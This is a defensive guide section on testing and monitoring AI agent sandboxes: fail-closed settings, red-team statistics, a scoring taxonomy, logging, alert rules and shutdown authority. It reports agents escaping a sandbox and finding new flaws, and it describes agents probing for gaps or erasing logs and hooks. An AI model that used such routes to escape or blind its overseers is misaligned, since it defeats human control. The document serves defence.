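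GitLab 19.6 introduced a setting called "Don't run flows when the sandbox is unavailable". When it is on, a job fails if it cannot start its sandbox. An administrator can apply the setting to a whole installation, and a group's owner can apply it to every project in the group. A project cannot turn it off in its own configuration file.

GitLab says the setting cannot guarantee isolation for projects that supply their own container image or a script that prepares the job. The setting checks that the job has a command called `srt`, the runtime's name, but these projects control which program has that name. This is another case of Commey's problem with names and objects, because the check confirms the sandbox program's name but not what the program does.

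The preparation script is also a risk because it runs outside the sandbox, before the sandbox starts. GitLab notes that the script can read all the job's environment variables, including login tokens belonging to the person who triggered the flow. GitLab reads the configuration file only from the project's main branch, so an agent cannot change it just by pushing a new branch. But anyone who can get a change merged can affect what runs with other people's tokens, so GitLab advises requiring a security reviewer's approval for changes to this file.

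The best protection against failing open is a limit that doesn't depend on the sandbox. GitLab suggests a firewall on the runner's machine, which still applies when the sandbox is missing. Before it starts the harness, the parser job's launcher can also run a short test program inside the sandbox that neither the agent nor the project can change. The program tries to read a marker in the home directory and contact the tester's server. If either attempt succeeds, the launcher ends the job.

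### What a clean result proves

Suppose the team makes n independent attempts to break the boundary and none succeeds. If each attempt has the same probability p of success, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

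p ≈ 3/n.

After 60 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 5%. After 3,000, it could be about 0.1%. Even that may be too high, since at that rate 1,000 attempts would have about a 63% chance of at least one failure.

The formula also requires independent trials. A file rule generally gives the same answer every time, so running one script 3,000 times is closer to one trial than to 3,000. Repetition is useful for the few tests that depend on timing, such as the one with the leftover process. For the rest, the team learns more by trying a new route than by repeating an old one. The formula is better suited to complete agent runs, because a model makes different choices each time.

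An attacker who adapts can succeed far more often than p suggests, because p is an average over the attempts the tester chose and the attacker chooses different ones. Suppose one approach in 10,000 gets through. A tester who picked 3,000 at random would miss it about 74% of the time and report an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate. An attacker who found that approach could use it every time, for a failure rate of 100%. OpenAI's rebuilt package service followed this pattern, as the agents found another flaw after the known one was closed.

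The team can partly allow for this by counting a whole attack campaign as one trial. In each campaign, a skilled person or a capable model gets the policy, a fixed amount of time and the results of each refusal, and can change approach as often as they like. If sixty campaigns all failed, that would suggest a success rate below about 5% per campaign for attackers with similar skill and time. A better attacker, or the same one with an extra week, could still succeed.

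Vendors' claims need the same care. CrowdStrike's *Secure Agent Harness Execution* reports that none of the security company's offensive agents has escaped its sandbox in extensive testing with various models. That is encouraging, but how strong the evidence is depends on how many separate campaigns the company ran, how long each lasted and whether the agents could learn from refusals. A customer should ask for those details and still test its own installation, since its policy and services will differ from CrowdStrike's.

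### Scores, checklists and official guidance

Most buyers will compare products before they can test any. *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, an open project published in March 2026, gives them a common scale. It divides a sandbox into seven layers: isolation from the host, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control of actions, and logging. It scores each layer from 0 to 4 for strength (how hard the control is to bypass) and from 0 to 3 for granularity (how finely the control can distinguish one resource from another).

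| Strength | Meaning | Example from the parser job |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No enforcement | A job whose sandbox failed to start |
| 1 | The program can ignore the control | Proxy settings in an environment variable |
| 2 | Software enforces the control; the program cannot bypass it from inside, but an operator can change it | The proxy's list of hosts |
| 3 | The kernel enforces the control, and nobody can undo it once applied | Landlock's file rules |
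| 4 | The resource does not exist inside the sandbox | No network device during the tests |

The scores make uneven protection easy to spot. E2B, a service that runs agents in small virtual machines, scores 4 for isolation but 1 for credentials, because the agent can read secrets from its environment. According to the taxonomy, the most common arrangement is a strong virtual machine with an open network and exposed credentials, which gives a false sense of security.

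TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of the software vendor Coder, explains that the taxonomy counts data theft as addressed only if a product scores at least 2 for files, network and credentials. The project's announcement gives scores for five products. By that rule, nono and Warden pass, while E2B, Leash and the local version of Claude Code fail because each scores 1 for credentials.

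A high strength score means that a program can't easily get around the rule, but the rule may still be wrong. For example, Claude Cowork's proxy enforced its allowlist as intended, but an attacker's account still received the user's files. The taxonomy also recommends combining products and taking the higher score at each layer, which is valid only if both products cover every process and route. If one product covers shell commands but not the agent's MCP servers, the combined score will be too high, so the team has to test the products together.

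The evidence behind the scores is also thin so far. The project has scored 26 products, but TechRadar reports that nearly all the entries came from documentation, not hands-on tests. The first version is still awaiting community review, according to its author. The project supplies a probe that a team can run against a real sandbox, and the probe's results would be much better evidence than the published scores.

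Coder's chief executive, whose company has a commercial interest in this market, also tried to use the seven layers to score the environment that OpenAI's agents escaped from. He mostly could not, because the public accounts he used left out the isolation mechanism, resource limits and file access. Buyers can use the layers as a list of details to request from a vendor.

An organisation could follow official and professional guidance and still have a file rule that fails. OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications and its security cheat sheet for agents list threats and countermeasures. TechRadar considers them useful as checklists but notes that they produce no comparable score. It describes the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, as higher-level because it covers how an organisation governs risk, not how to grade a sandbox.

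GitLab (2026) reports that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched a programme on agent security standards in February, covering how agents should prove their identity, obtain permission and leave an audit record. GitLab, which sells a product for this market, describes the programme as already being a formal reference. OpenAI's August guide describes many existing frameworks and protocols as still being extended to suit agents.

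| Method | What it provides | Can it show that a boundary works? |
|---|---|---|
| The team's own tests | Results for its policy, software and services | Yes, for the routes and versions tested |
| The taxonomy's probe | Results from a running sandbox | Partly; it cannot determine what this job should forbid |
| The taxonomy's published scores | A comparison of products' designs | No; most rest on documentation |
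| OpenAI's guide | Failures to test and controls to check | No, but it helps a team write tests |
| OWASP's lists | Threats and countermeasures | No |
| NIST's risk framework | A way to assign and manage risk | No |

Lists are most useful before testing, when the team is deciding what to try. OpenAI also recommends MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems, for this purpose. The team can note which test covers each relevant item and see from the items without a test where evidence is missing.

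### What to record

Testing covers only the routes somebody thought of, so the team also needs a record of what the agent does in use. OpenAI's minimum record includes the person who started the work, the agent and the task, the policy in force, each action and its destination, any approval or refusal, and the actual effect. The record should also connect to the organisation's other security logs.

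In the parser job, this information is spread across four logs. The harness can record the model's tool calls, which often help explain why an action happened. The kernel records refused file requests, including those from programs the harness had no record of. The proxy records destinations, and the broker records branches and drafts. The launcher should give each job an identifier that appears in all four logs, and should record whether the sandbox started and which policy version it used.

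Commercial tools cover part of this. GitLab's *AI Governance* describes a dashboard, still in beta, that records each session's prompt, tools, MCP servers, model and project. Staff can download an unalterable copy of the record or send the events to a security monitoring system. But the dashboard collects sessions from Cursor and Codex on developers' machines only every 30 minutes, which may be too late to stop an agent. It captures Claude Code's activity through the agent's own hooks, so the team must keep the agent from editing those hooks.

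Logs should go to storage outside the boundary, where the agent cannot write directly. Otherwise, a hijacked agent could erase the record of its actions. The logs may also contain source code, personal data or passwords. OpenAI advises keeping the details needed to reconstruct decisions while removing or protecting sensitive content.

### Which signs need a response

InfoQ's *GitLab Warns That AI Agent Sandboxes Are Only as Secure as Their Network Access* (2026) suggests watching for unexpected commands, unusual network requests, attempts to reach credentials, contact with services outside the job, and repeated failures followed by new approaches. Ordinary work produces some of these too, so the team should decide in advance which ones should stop the job. OpenAI's staff saw warnings weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion and let the work continue.

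For the parser job, the rules might be as follows.

| Sign | Why it matters | First response |
|---|---|---|
| The start-up check reads the marker or reaches the tester's server | The sandbox may be missing | The launcher ends the job |
| Somebody uses a marker credential | No legitimate step needs it | End the job and revoke its tokens |
| The agent requests the mirror's administrative functions | Installing a library never requires them | End the job and isolate the mirror |
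| A log stops while the job continues | A control may have failed, or somebody may have altered it | End the job |
| Several refusals lead to new attempts at the same result | The agent may be looking for a gap | Pause the job until a person has read the log |
| A known library makes one refused connection | It may only be reporting usage | Record it and review it later |

Marker credentials help here because data theft can look like an ordinary authorised call. The team can leave a worthless key in the developer's home directory and set an alert on the account it belongs to. Any use of the key means something has crossed the file boundary, even if every other log looks normal.

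### Who can stop the agent

A person who receives an alert needs the authority to act on it. OpenAI recommends documenting who responds for each agent, how they stop unsafe work and what must happen before it resumes. For the parser job, the developer and the security engineer on call should each be able to stop the agent without consulting anyone. Restarting it can require both of them, since waiting does little harm compared with a hasty restart that may repeat the original problem.

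The launcher should handle the clearest cases itself, because an agent that runs 40 commands a minute can run 600 more in the 15 minutes a person might take to respond. OpenAI would limit automatic responses to containment measures that people have approved beforehand, and leave serious or ambiguous incidents to human judgement. Ending one parser job meets that condition because the work is easy to repeat, but shutting down a mirror that the whole company uses may not.

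Responders have to stop the agent and cancel its access separately. They must then find out whether data crossed the boundary and whether other jobs have the same weakness. TechRadar notes that the sandbox taxonomy has no layer for this stage and does not measure how quickly an alert reaches a person. A product with excellent scores may still leave the team unable to respond.

A drill can fill that gap. OpenAI suggests rehearsing a compromised tool and an attempted transfer of sensitive data before giving agents broad autonomy. In the test copy of the parser job, somebody could use a marker credential without warning the staff on call. The team would then measure how long it took a person to see the alert, the last process to end, and the code host to refuse the job's token. If the processes ended in one minute but the token worked for another hour, the team should shorten the token's life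 or find a faster way to revoke it.

### When to test again

A test result applies to the versions the team tested. When a model, tool, integration or permission changes materially, Karliner recommends repeating the tests relevant to that change.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Policy, launcher, sandbox or operating system | All scripted attempts and the permitted work |
| A new tool, or an update that adds a function | Attempts using the tool alone and with the agent's other tools |
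| An outside service's software, login or network access | Every attempt through that service, after redrawing the map of the agent's reach |
| The model or its standing instructions | Adaptive campaigns and the permitted work |
| More data or fewer approvals | Everything, after reassessing the possible harm |

Tool updates are easy to miss because the tool keeps its name. OpenAI gives the example of a connector that could only read until an update let it write. OpenAI advises blocking new functions until the responsible person has reviewed them. The team can have the launcher compare each tool's functions with the approved list and refuse any additions.

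Changing the model doesn't affect the scripted test results, because those tests don't use one. But the new model may find a route that the old one missed, or fail to finish permitted work that the old one completed. The team should keep the old model in use until the new one has been tested in the campaigns and on the ordinary parser job.
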